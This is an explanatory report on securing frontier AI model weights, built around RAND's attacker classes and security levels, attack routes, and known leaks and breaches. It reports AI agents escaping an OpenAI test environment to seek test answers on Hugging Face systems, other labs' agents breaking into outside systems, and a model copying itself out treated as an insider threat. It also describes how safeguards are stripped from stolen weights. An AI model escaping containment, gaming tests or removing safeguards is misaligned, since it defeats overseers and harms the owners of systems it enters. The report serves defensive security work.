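# Model-weight security and who ends up controlling frontier AI

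## What does it mean to say that stolen weights are released to the thief?

Model-weight security is the part of computer security that tries to keep trained AI models in the hands of the people who made them. A system such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Each connection in the web has a strength, stored as a number. During training, the developer feeds the network text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers when the network makes mistakes. These numbers are the model weights, and model-weight security protects the file they are stored in. The weights contain almost everything the model has learned, so anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

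A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is published for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control every dealing a customer has with the helper, while other helpers "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

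Stolen weights are "released" to the thief in the sense that, for this one party, the result is much the same as if the developer had published them. The thief has a copy of a closed-weight model to keep and use, though the developer never agreed to it. Security specialists call copying the weights out of a system without permission exfiltration. The thief may be an outsider or an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access who takes the weights or helps someone else take them.

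### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

The argument concerns frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The most compute-intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Staff then refine the model with examples and feedback.

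A 2024 study of weight theft by RAND, a US research organisation, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND singled out the weights because they are the product of everything that went into training. A rival without them has to assemble its own chips, data and algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind a model). A thief who has them needs only the computing power for inference, which means running a trained model, and the architecture, the layout of the network into which the weights fit. RAND did not expect the architecture to delay a thief for long, because it is a small piece of information that many engineers have to know and that a thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

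RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. That is about two-thirds of a cent per thousand words, at four tokens to three words. RAND prints the figure as a price per single word, but its own conversion rate does not support that. At the per-token price, the $78 million for GPT-4's training would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is from 2024, and newer "reasoning" models use more computing power per answer because they write out long intermediate steps first. Using a model still costs far less than making one, although a thief who wants to run thousands of copies at once needs a data centre.

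Copying the weights is quick. RAND put the weights of frontier models at terabytes, and a terabyte takes a little over two hours to move over a one-gigabit line. The size helps the defender somewhat, because an outflow of terabytes is easier to spot than an email containing the architecture, and RAND expected the files to grow. Most uses of a model also don't require free access to the whole file, so a developer can put it behind an interface that only passes requests in and answers out. The thief's main difficulty is getting past such defences.

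### Which safeguards stay behind

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system that a company builds around it, such as ChatGPT, with its chat window, web access and content filters. A thief who takes the weights gets the model but not the system, and so loses some useful software but also escapes the provider's supervision. On its own servers, a provider can screen requests and answers, keep logs, monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans, ban users and correct a fault for everybody at once. CBS News reports that in 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, some of them in ways that could support biological weapons development. A provider can't apply any of these measures to a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

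Other safeguards are part of the weights, so the thief gets them too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, largely by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. But the thief can train the model further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites work in which relatively few examples were enough to remove such safeguards while the model kept its full capabilities. Hobbyists remove refusals from open-weight models with a technique called "abliteration", and CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

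Developers do not dispute that people who have a model's weights can remove safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in 2024, that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model". Google DeepMind (2025) stated more firmly that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

One kind of protection holds up better after a theft. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the thief cannot recover the missing knowledge just by removing safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report research in which such filtering worked ten times better against later harmful retraining than defences added at the end. But filtering is costly and error-prone, and it can remove useful knowledge too. For example, it would be hard to remove a model's ability to break into computers without damaging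 the programming skill that customers pay for.

### The argument in five premises

Put step by step, the argument runs:

1. A model's capability sits in a file, and a file can be copied.
2. Whoever defeats the developer's security can have the file.
3. The thief can run the model.
4. The thief gets the capability earlier than it otherwise would have.
5. Some of the parties who could steal the model are less careful than the developer, and the harm depends on them.

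The conclusion is that anyone deciding whether to train a frontier model should judge the decision by what everyone who will hold a working copy of the weights, lawfully or not, would do with it. The developer's good intentions apply to only one of these holders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized a version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

Few would dispute that a model's capability sits in a file that can be copied, and whether a thief can run the model depends mostly on how much hardware the thief has. Those who might defeat the developer's security range from lone amateurs to national intelligence agencies, and they face different obstacles. RAND sorts attackers into five classes, with a matching level of protection for each. Even good security does not make a model's capability exclusive, because a rival can copy it through distillation,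 which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers without access to the weights.

The effect of a theft depends largely on how much earlier it gives the thief a capability than the thief would otherwise have had it. If the thief would have trained an equal model a week later, the theft changes very little. In a passage arguing for hardware to protect weights, *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Bengio and colleagues, however, estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than one year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If the same is true of the capability in question, a party that cannot train its own model could wait a year and download one, so theft would save it at most a year.

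Care describes a holder's conduct, specifically how far it tests, restrains and guards a model against misuse, loss of control and further theft. A holder can be careful in one of these ways and careless in another. A well-meaning university group might use the model with restraint but leave the file on a badly protected server, while a spy agency might guard the same file closely and use the model to attack another country's power grid. The main reason to expect less care from thieves in general, given by Bengio and colleagues, is that thieves face none of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now push companies to deploy models safely. This is convincing for a criminal gang but only partly so for a large state, because a government has its own reasons to fear losing control of a powerful system or losing the file to a rival.

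How much the worst holder matters also depends on the harm. The argument is strongest for harms that one holder can cause alone, such as starting a pandemic or letting a dangerous system run out of control, because careful holders do nothing to offset them. Fraud and spam add up across everyone who commits them, so one more fraudster with a good model makes a smaller difference.

People often shorten the last premise to the claim that a model is only as safe as its "least careful actor". This makes sense only if the phrase means the least careful party able to obtain the weights, since the most reckless person on earth can in all likelihood neither steal the file nor run it. Which parties can obtain the weights depends on the developer's security, and better security leaves fewer of them. After a theft, it also depends on the thief's security. A criminal group that could never have broken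 into the developer might buy the file from the agency that did, or steal it from a careless employee at that agency.

### Kept, stolen or published

Unlike the owner of a stolen car, a developer whose weights are stolen still has them. It goes on serving its customers, and whatever good the model does for them continues. When security is weak, the benefits of training have to be weighed against the harm a thief may do with the weights, multiplied by the probability of theft. The thief's copy lacks the developer's later corrections and improvements, although a capable thief can train it further.

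| | Who holds the weights | Where the provider's own safeguards apply | Who knows | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | The developer | To every outside user | The developer controls what it discloses | It can restrict or withdraw the model |
| Stolen | The developer, the thief, and anyone the thief passes the file to | Only to the developer's customers | The thief, and perhaps the developer, later | No |
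| Published | Anyone who downloads the file | Only where people use the developer's own service | Everyone | No, though hosting sites can remove copies |

Publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as having them stolen. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy keeps it. When weights are stolen, there is usually no site that could be asked to remove them.

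Unlike a stolen model, a published one is available to defenders and independent researchers as well as attackers. A developer that plans to publish can also first test what happens when someone removes the safeguards, or release the model to gradually larger groups of users. A thief takes a model whose developer was relying on its servers to provide much of the protection. Theft is less severe in one respect. RAND points out that once a model is public, there is no value in securing particular copies, whereas after a single theft the developer's security still keeps everyone else out.

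Google treats publishing a model's weights as a decision and their theft as a failure, but it groups the misuse of "deployed or exfiltrated models" together. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards on the use of a model with dangerous misuse capabilities only when the company offers it to outsiders. The framework requires Google to secure the weights during further development too, unless Google judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. The argument that stolen weights are released to the thief supports this earlier protection, because weights can be stolen before a model has any customers.

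A developer may also not know that someone else holds its weights. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, disclosed a break-in in early October 2026 and at first reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. In November it corrected this. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the investigation had found the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Nothing indicates that these were frontier models, and Fireworks has not said whether the intruder took a usable copy. But even with a cybersecurity firm helping it investigate, Fireworks took about a month to correct its account, and a thief with a working model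 could have been running it all that time.

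## Which attackers can take the weights at each level of security?

Defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence agency, so a developer that calls its security "strong" gives little idea of which attackers it can keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), RAND's study of weight theft, proposed a common scale with five classes of attacker and five matching levels of protection. The scale is based on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials, senior staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. Other researchers have adopted it, sometimes with changes.

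### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes describe operations rather than people or countries, because a powerful state can also mount a small, low-effort attack.

| Class | Comparable effort | Time | Budget | Who mounts such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
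| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professionals, and hacker groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far less money | Months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state behind them | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
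| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a state behind them | Years | Up to $1 billion | The strongest states, for a handful of top priorities |

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints these definitions and extends the scale to the theft of know-how, which is harder to guard than a single file.

The budgets cover one operation and leave out whatever the attacker already owns, which makes a large difference for states. An agency that has spent years building tools and tapping communication networks can use them against one more target at little extra cost, so RAND warns against judging a system's security by the price of a single break-in. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 operations are rare because even a state has to choose among them. RAND cites a claim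 that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on all its cyber work. If so, a single $1 billion operation would exceed its entire annual cyber budget.

Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3 alongside criminal groups. A disgruntled researcher has far less than a criminal group's million dollars but doesn't need it, because they already have building access and a working account. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap.

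RAND defines each class of attacker by comparison with a human team, so AI tools can move an attacker up a class. In a proposal for the US think tank IFP, members of the RAND team expect AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. An amateur whose AI assistant does the work of ten professionals would count as OC3, regardless of how much the amateur had spent. Each security level would still stop the same class of operation, but more people could mount an operation that gets past it.

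### Thirty-eight routes to the file

RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer break-ins: running unauthorised code, abusing genuine credentials, defeating the access-control system, and bypassing it through a bad setting or a forgotten copy. One is specific to AI and includes attacks on machine-learning software and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. The other four are unusual ways of reaching protected data, such as eavesdropping; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and the use of people whom the attacker bribes, blackmails or plants. RAND generally kept a route on the list only if it found evidence that someone had used it or if several experts vouched for it.

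For each route, the experts estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed, on a scale from 1 to 5. On one AI-specific route, an amateur scores 1 and the most capable state scores 5. According to RAND's press release for the study (2024), the amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of success on that route and the state more than 80 percent.

Amateurs score 1 on at least 27 of the 38 routes, while top-priority state operations score 4 or 5 on at least 28. The score rises most sharply for bribery and extortion, from 1 for a lone professional to 4 for a criminal group. Only states can use some routes, such as armed break-ins and placing an agent in a job at the company. RAND counts eight such routes in its main text and "about a dozen" in its summary, but at least nine qualify by its own scores, so the study's numbers are approximate even where they look exact.

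### What each level keeps out

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND assigned each measure against an attack route to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that route, then adjusted the lists with the experts. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also has all the protections from SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | Independent layers | Who can still get in |
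|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, prompt software updates, commercial security products, access logs | No number set | Professional hackers, insiders, states |
| SL2 | Lone professionals and opportunists (OC2) | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | No number set | Insiders, organised crime, states |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access, interfaces that hinder copying, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme | Two | States, and the occasional gang or insider |
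| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff | Four | Top-priority state operations, and some standard ones |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations (OC5) | A network cut off from the outside, supervised access for everyone, mathematical checks of key hardware | Eight | Some top-priority state operations |

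Independent layers of defence each hold when the others fail, so a thief has to defeat all of them. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while a computer works on it, so even someone who controls the machine cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it too immature for production use.

SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary security measures properly throughout the company. Its threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a developer at this level. A resentful engineer could still steal the weights from a company that meets every SL2 requirement. SL3 addresses this by letting staff access the weights only through an interface that makes copying harder, which also hinders an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

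At SL4 the developer relies on hardware instead of software for protection at the critical points. RAND asks for four layers of protection because states know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. At SL5 the weights sit on an isolated network except when they are serving customers, and even approved staff cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room.

Reaching SL3 reduces the number of possible thieves more than reaching any other level. Below SL3, criminal groups, terrorists and employees can plausibly steal the weights. At SL3 and above, the remaining thieves are mostly states, which have more reason to handle the weights carefully, so SL4 and SL5 matter mainly for which governments hold the capability. They also reduce the risk of careless handling if a government that steals the weights would guard them badly.

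RAND assumes that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret, so a developer's own government is a special case. RAND expects developers to have a much harder time protecting their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. Its measures largely depend on the police and courts being on the developer's side.

### How much protection is "likely" protection?

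RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" criminal groups or insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart "most standard operations" by leading institutions. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". RAND attaches no probability to any of these phrases. It also presents its lists of measures as guidelines, not a compliance regime, so a developer that implements every measure listed for SL3 may still fall short of SL3, and one with different measures may reach it.

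Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI development, counts a developer as having reached a level only if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. The 95 percent threshold is stricter than "likely", but the two-month window makes the test weaker than it seems, because an OC4 operation can last a year and an OC5 operation several years. A developer that could hold out for only three months would pass the test and still lose the model to a state that kept trying for longer.

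The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion on a single attempt against a hypothetical ordinary technology company with SL1 protection. A frontier developer with better defences should be harder to steal from than the scores suggest. But Nevo and colleagues point out that the chance of success grows with repeated attempts.

If each attack has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that five independent attacks all fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. Even with Dean's 95 percent protection, ten independent attempts have a 40 percent chance of at least one success.

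But the attempts may not be independent. If the 20 percent reflects doubt about whether the developer left some hole open at all, five tries at the same hole succeed about as often as one. The true chance of at least one success would lie somewhere between 20 and 67 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than that, and a defender who notices the failures could lower the attacker's chances. Leading states run hundreds of OC4 operations, though spread over many targets, so a developer should still plan for several attempts.

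Each added layer of defence lowers an attacker's overall chance of success, because the chances of getting through each layer multiply. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance at each layer, two layers cut the overall chance to 9 percent and four cut it to under 1 percent. A state with an 80 percent chance at each layer still has a 41 percent chance of getting through four layers and a 17 percent chance of getting through eight. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why RAND doubles the number of layers from SL3 to SL4 and again to SL5. The benefit disappears if one administrator or supplier can open several layers at once.

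Securing one route to the weights does not protect the others. If a developer has six independent weak points, each with a 10 percent chance of letting a thief in, the total risk is 47 percent. Spending the whole security budget on closing one of them completely lowers the risk only to 41 percent. RAND gives the example of a spare copy of the weights on a less secure machine, which a thief can take however well the developer guards the main copy.

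RAND thinks its assessments are more likely to be too low than too high. Public evidence covers only attacks that were discovered and disclosed, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores also date from 2024 and estimate what was feasible then.

### Slowing the file down

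Because the weights are so large, a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. A 10-terabyte file is 80 trillion bits, which takes about 22 hours to send at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, about 93 days at 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, and more than two and a half years at one megabit a second. To keep such a file from leaving within Dean's two months, the developer would have to hold the outflow below about 15 megabits a second.

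Such a limit works even against thieves nobody has noticed, including those using a stolen account or an unknown software flaw, as long as hardware enforces it. The developer gains weeks to spot the leak, and may have replaced the model with a better one before the copy is complete.

But the limit has to cover all outgoing connections combined, because ten connections at 10 megabits per second each would cut the 93 days to about nine. A smaller file would also take proportionately less time to steal. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on drives, so RAND pairs it with a ban on personal devices near the weights.

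RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether limits of this kind are practical. Some called them incredibly useful and saw little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to it. Much depends on what the data centre does. At about four characters per token, 10 megabits a second carries some 300,000 tokens of plain text every second, which is a great deal for a research team but very little for a chatbot with users worldwide. The limits are even harder to apply to training across several sites, because the sites have to exchange huge files constantly.

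The difficulty may explain a difference between the two scales. RAND first requires hardware limits on output at SL4, whereas Dean describes restricting the fast connections out of data centres as the main challenge in reaching SL3. A developer could therefore meet RAND's SL3 list without the control that Dean considers central to that level.

### Does anything stop the strongest states?

The experts agreed fairly closely about weak attackers and ordinary hacking. They also agreed about what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed over details of SL3. RAND reports that opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that the SL3 measures are enough against everyone to the view that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

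Most of the evidence on what states can do is secret, so outsiders have to judge from the operations that have come to light. The public evidence weighs against optimism about keeping states out. RAND lists severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. SL3 also does not address several attack routes that RAND's scores put within a state's reach. Comparing weights with the breached systems may somewhat overstate the danger, because a file that large is harder to steal.

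The pessimists are harder to refute, but their claim is also very sweeping. Even against a company with SL1 protection, the strongest states score 3 or less on at least nine of the 38 routes. Better defences can also make a theft slower, more expensive and riskier, which matters when a state can run only a handful of top-priority operations and has other targets. The pessimists may well be right that a leading state would eventually get the weights if it wanted them above all else, but it doesn't follow that SL4 measures are a waste.

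Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let more people use a model without being able to copy it.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It saw no way to use off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, including a device that would hold the weights and answer requests without ever releasing them. RAND thought that developing and installing the critical measures might take about five years, and that the full set would probably need help from national security agencies. Most of the security professionals Dean polled at workshops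 also expected SL5 to require government help.

### From guidelines to specifications

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, brings SL3 much closer to a specification. It sets out 262 controls against 31 attack routes that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST that many security departments already use, and designed them so that a developer could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. That timeline is an aim, not a company's actual experience, but it fits RAND's 2024 estimate that most of its urgent recommendations were feasible within about a year. A developer that completes all 262 controls will be prepared for attacks by organised crime and its own staff, but SL3 is not meant to stop standard state operations.

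Work on SL5 is at an earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose participants include security staff from frontier AI companies. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions.

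The design uses a network with no connection to the outside world, which may link several sites. Computers can access the weights directly only in the network's "weight enclaves", each of which sits in a single facility. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave; every program must first pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if the other measures fail, and anything too large to send within that limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Staff without the highest clearance may enter the protected areas only with a constant escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Thiergart and colleagues also require shielding against radio leakage and ban wireless devices.

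The network avoids the conflict between isolation and serving customers largely by excluding customers and supporting only model development, training and internal use. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose AI systems are close to automating AI research, when a model may be worth more to the company for internal use than for sale. For models that must answer outside requests, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with one-way data links and mathematically verified protocols, though these would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

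Some of the necessary equipment is not yet available. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection depends on a separate processor instead of the AI chip itself, and makers of commercial AI chips do not claim that their products withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so developers have to press suppliers for them well in advance.

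The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider. Most defences against spies would also hinder such a model, but Thiergart and colleagues have not yet written measures specifically for it. They cannot say whether encryption would secure long-distance links between sites against a state; if not, companies might be unable to train an SL5 model across several data centres. They are also unsure whether a private employer can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government involvement, such as classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

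## How well are the leading models guarded, and has any been stolen?

Frontier developers publish too little about their security for an outsider to place them on RAND's scale, so the available ratings are estimates by people who know the industry.

### Estimates of the levels reached

In *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (Thiergart, 2025). She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, while some seemed to be much lower. She warned that none of this was "publicly stated anywhere". She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, though she expected companies to move the files into data centres. RAND's SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, so a company with copies on laptops had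 not finished SL2, however good its other defences were.

Dean's April 2025 forecast gave similar ratings. He put startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 for their weights in December 2024 and thought Google might be at SL3. He rated the startups lower mainly because of insiders, assuming that around 1,000 employees at a leading company could interact with the weights in their daily work. He also assumed that about 0.5 percent of the staff with access to the most sensitive research were leaking it to a foreign power, a rate he based roughly on the Manhattan Project.

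At that rate, a group of 1,000 people would include five leakers on average. If each person's loyalty is independent, the chance of having no leaker is under 1 percent. At a tenth of the rate, the chance of at least one leaker is still 39 percent. These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements, and a spy who can describe a training method in conversation may still have no way to take out terabytes of weights. But they show why SL2, which leaves insiders out of its threat model, is inadequate for a company of that size.

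The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Thiergart cited the AI 2027 scenario in her talk, and Dean drew on polls of professionals at AI security workshops, so both reflect the views of a small community. They also measure slightly different things, because Dean's definitions of the levels differ from RAND's. Both are well over a year old. Dean expected leading companies to reach SL3 during 2026, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they have. Even RAND, in its July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower levels.

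Even a full published list of a company's security measures would not establish how secure it is. Better evidence would come from hired experts who try to steal the weights and from auditors who inspect the access logs. A company has good reason to keep the details of such tests private, since they would show real thieves where to try. Outsiders have only the company's own descriptions, remarks by people who have dealt with its staff, and incidents that become public. Bengio and colleagues concluded that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

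If Thiergart was right, then in mid-2025 a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee could plausibly have robbed several of the leading companies.

### Leaks that were not break-ins

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model-weight theft as of December 2025. Yet Nevo and colleagues had already cited two cases in which weights got out against the developer's wishes.

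The first case was Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta published the weights of the next version itself that July, as VentureBeat noted. The second case came in January 2024, when a model resembling those of the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model.

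Whether these count as thefts depends on the definition. Meta and Mistral each gave the file to outsiders on conditions, and in each case one of the outsiders broke the conditions. Nobody hacked into either company. Bengio and colleagues mention theft and leakage separately, so their finding is consistent with the two leaks. Still, a customer's employee who leaks a file he was trusted with is doing much the same thing as a developer's employee who leaks one, and security specialists would treat both as insiders.

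Neither leak exposed a leading model. GPT-4 came out within weeks of the LLaMA leak and was far more capable, and the Mistral model was already old. The harm also differed from that of a secret theft, because everyone received the file at once and the developer knew within days. The leaks do show that a developer's own defences cannot protect a copy it has shared, so a developer that lets a cloud company or a large customer host its model depends on that partner's security too.

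### The engineer who took Google's know-how

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer was of trade secrets about AI hardware and software, not model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account while building ties with technology companies in China. Thiergart, speaking before the trial, said Ding had taken more than 500 documents about chip design. The material covered Google's own AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

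Ding's success is weak evidence that he could have taken a model. He took know-how about training and running models, which would help a rival build a data centre but contains no trained model. A few thousand pages of plain text come to perhaps ten megabytes, about a millionth of a 10-terabyte weight file. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the weights for months would let such documents through in seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that people can pick up some insights from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

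The Ding case is better evidence about detection. Thiergart described Google as the company most people regard as a leader in security. Prosecutors dated the first copying to May 2022, and it continued for about a year. Google did not catch Ding until the end of 2023, around the time he resigned. The public learned of the case when prosecutors charged him in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began.

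### A theft of unfinished models

The closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights since December 2025 has been the break-in at Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company. The Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the "incomplete models" in the company's November notice as incomplete model weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators traced the first intrusion to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. On 24 October, less than three weeks after Fireworks discovered that intrusion, attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider.

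The notice is evidence only that criminals can get at model files on commercial servers. Fireworks mostly serves open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the valuable part of such a file is usually what a customer has added through further training.

The same criminals may have had little use for the weights. Fireworks connected the break-ins to a wider series of attacks that Google's security researchers call "LLMJacking", in which criminals take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and that total charges reached $1 million for some. The victim pays for the computing when a gang resells stolen access, but a gang that stole the weights would have to find and pay for the hardware itself. This may explain why criminals who could have stolen an SL2 company's weights have apparently preferred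 to steal passwords.

### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the agents (models that act on their own through software tools) got out of the test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to the test. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's statement that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Anthropic has also reported that its agents broke into outside systems, and Meta and Google have described similar behaviour by theirs.

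In these incidents, companies testing a dangerous capability failed to stop the system under test from reaching the outside world. That is a reason to doubt the same companies' other barriers, since keeping weights secure also depends on controlling what leaves the network.

This inference has limits, however. A test environment is separate from the storage where a company keeps its weights, and it may be less well protected. Attacking a website takes only a small amount of outgoing traffic, whereas stealing a frontier model means moving terabytes. A running agent also does not automatically have access to its own weights. The server reads the file to produce the agent's answers, and the agent normally receives only text. To copy itself out, an agent would have to break into the storage as well as out of the network. The July incident did not involve this, and it is not an example of weight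 theft.

Detection worked better here than in the Ding case, at least at first. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it, and OpenAI writes that its own security team also spotted the unusual activity. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relays a report that OpenAI took ten days to inform it. OpenAI is an American company and was prepared to admit responsibility, which a foreign intelligence agency would not have done.

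### How much silence is worth

No government or company has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. This is some evidence that nobody has, but how much depends on how likely a theft would be to become public.

Suppose that, before considering the lack of public reports, an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that somebody has stolen a frontier model, and a 20 percent chance that the public would know about a theft by now if there had been one. Out of 1,000 worlds that fit this description, 300 have had a theft, which is public in 60 and secret in 240. The other 700 have had no theft and, ignoring false reports, no news of one. The public therefore hears nothing in 940 worlds, and a theft has happened in 240 of them, or about 26 percent. Hearing nothing has lowered the estimate by only about four percentage points.

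Other starting points give different results:

| Estimate before considering the silence | If a theft had a 20% chance of being public | If it had a 50% chance | If it had a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 13% |

The lack of reported thefts is strong evidence that none happened only in the last column, where thefts nearly always become public. For thefts by states, the first column is probably closer to the truth. Hackers whom US officials linked to Chinese intelligence entered the reservation system of the hotel group Starwood in 2014, and its new owner, Marriott, discovered them only in 2018. Russian intelligence got into the software company SolarWinds in 2019, and the public learned of it in December 2020, after a security firm among the victims investigated its own breach. Both operations eventually became public, so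 they are among the easier ones to discover. The experts who spoke to RAND said that most well-resourced state attacks never become public.

The cases in this section also came to light in ways that a careful state would avoid. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers put the files on the open internet. Ding set up his own company in China and promoted it to investors. At Fireworks, the criminals took customers' data, so the company had to warn those customers.

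A state that stole a model for its own use could run the copy in a guarded data centre, and the developer would notice nothing missing. If the state's companies later released a model that behaved much like the stolen one, observers could attribute the resemblance to distillation rather than theft.

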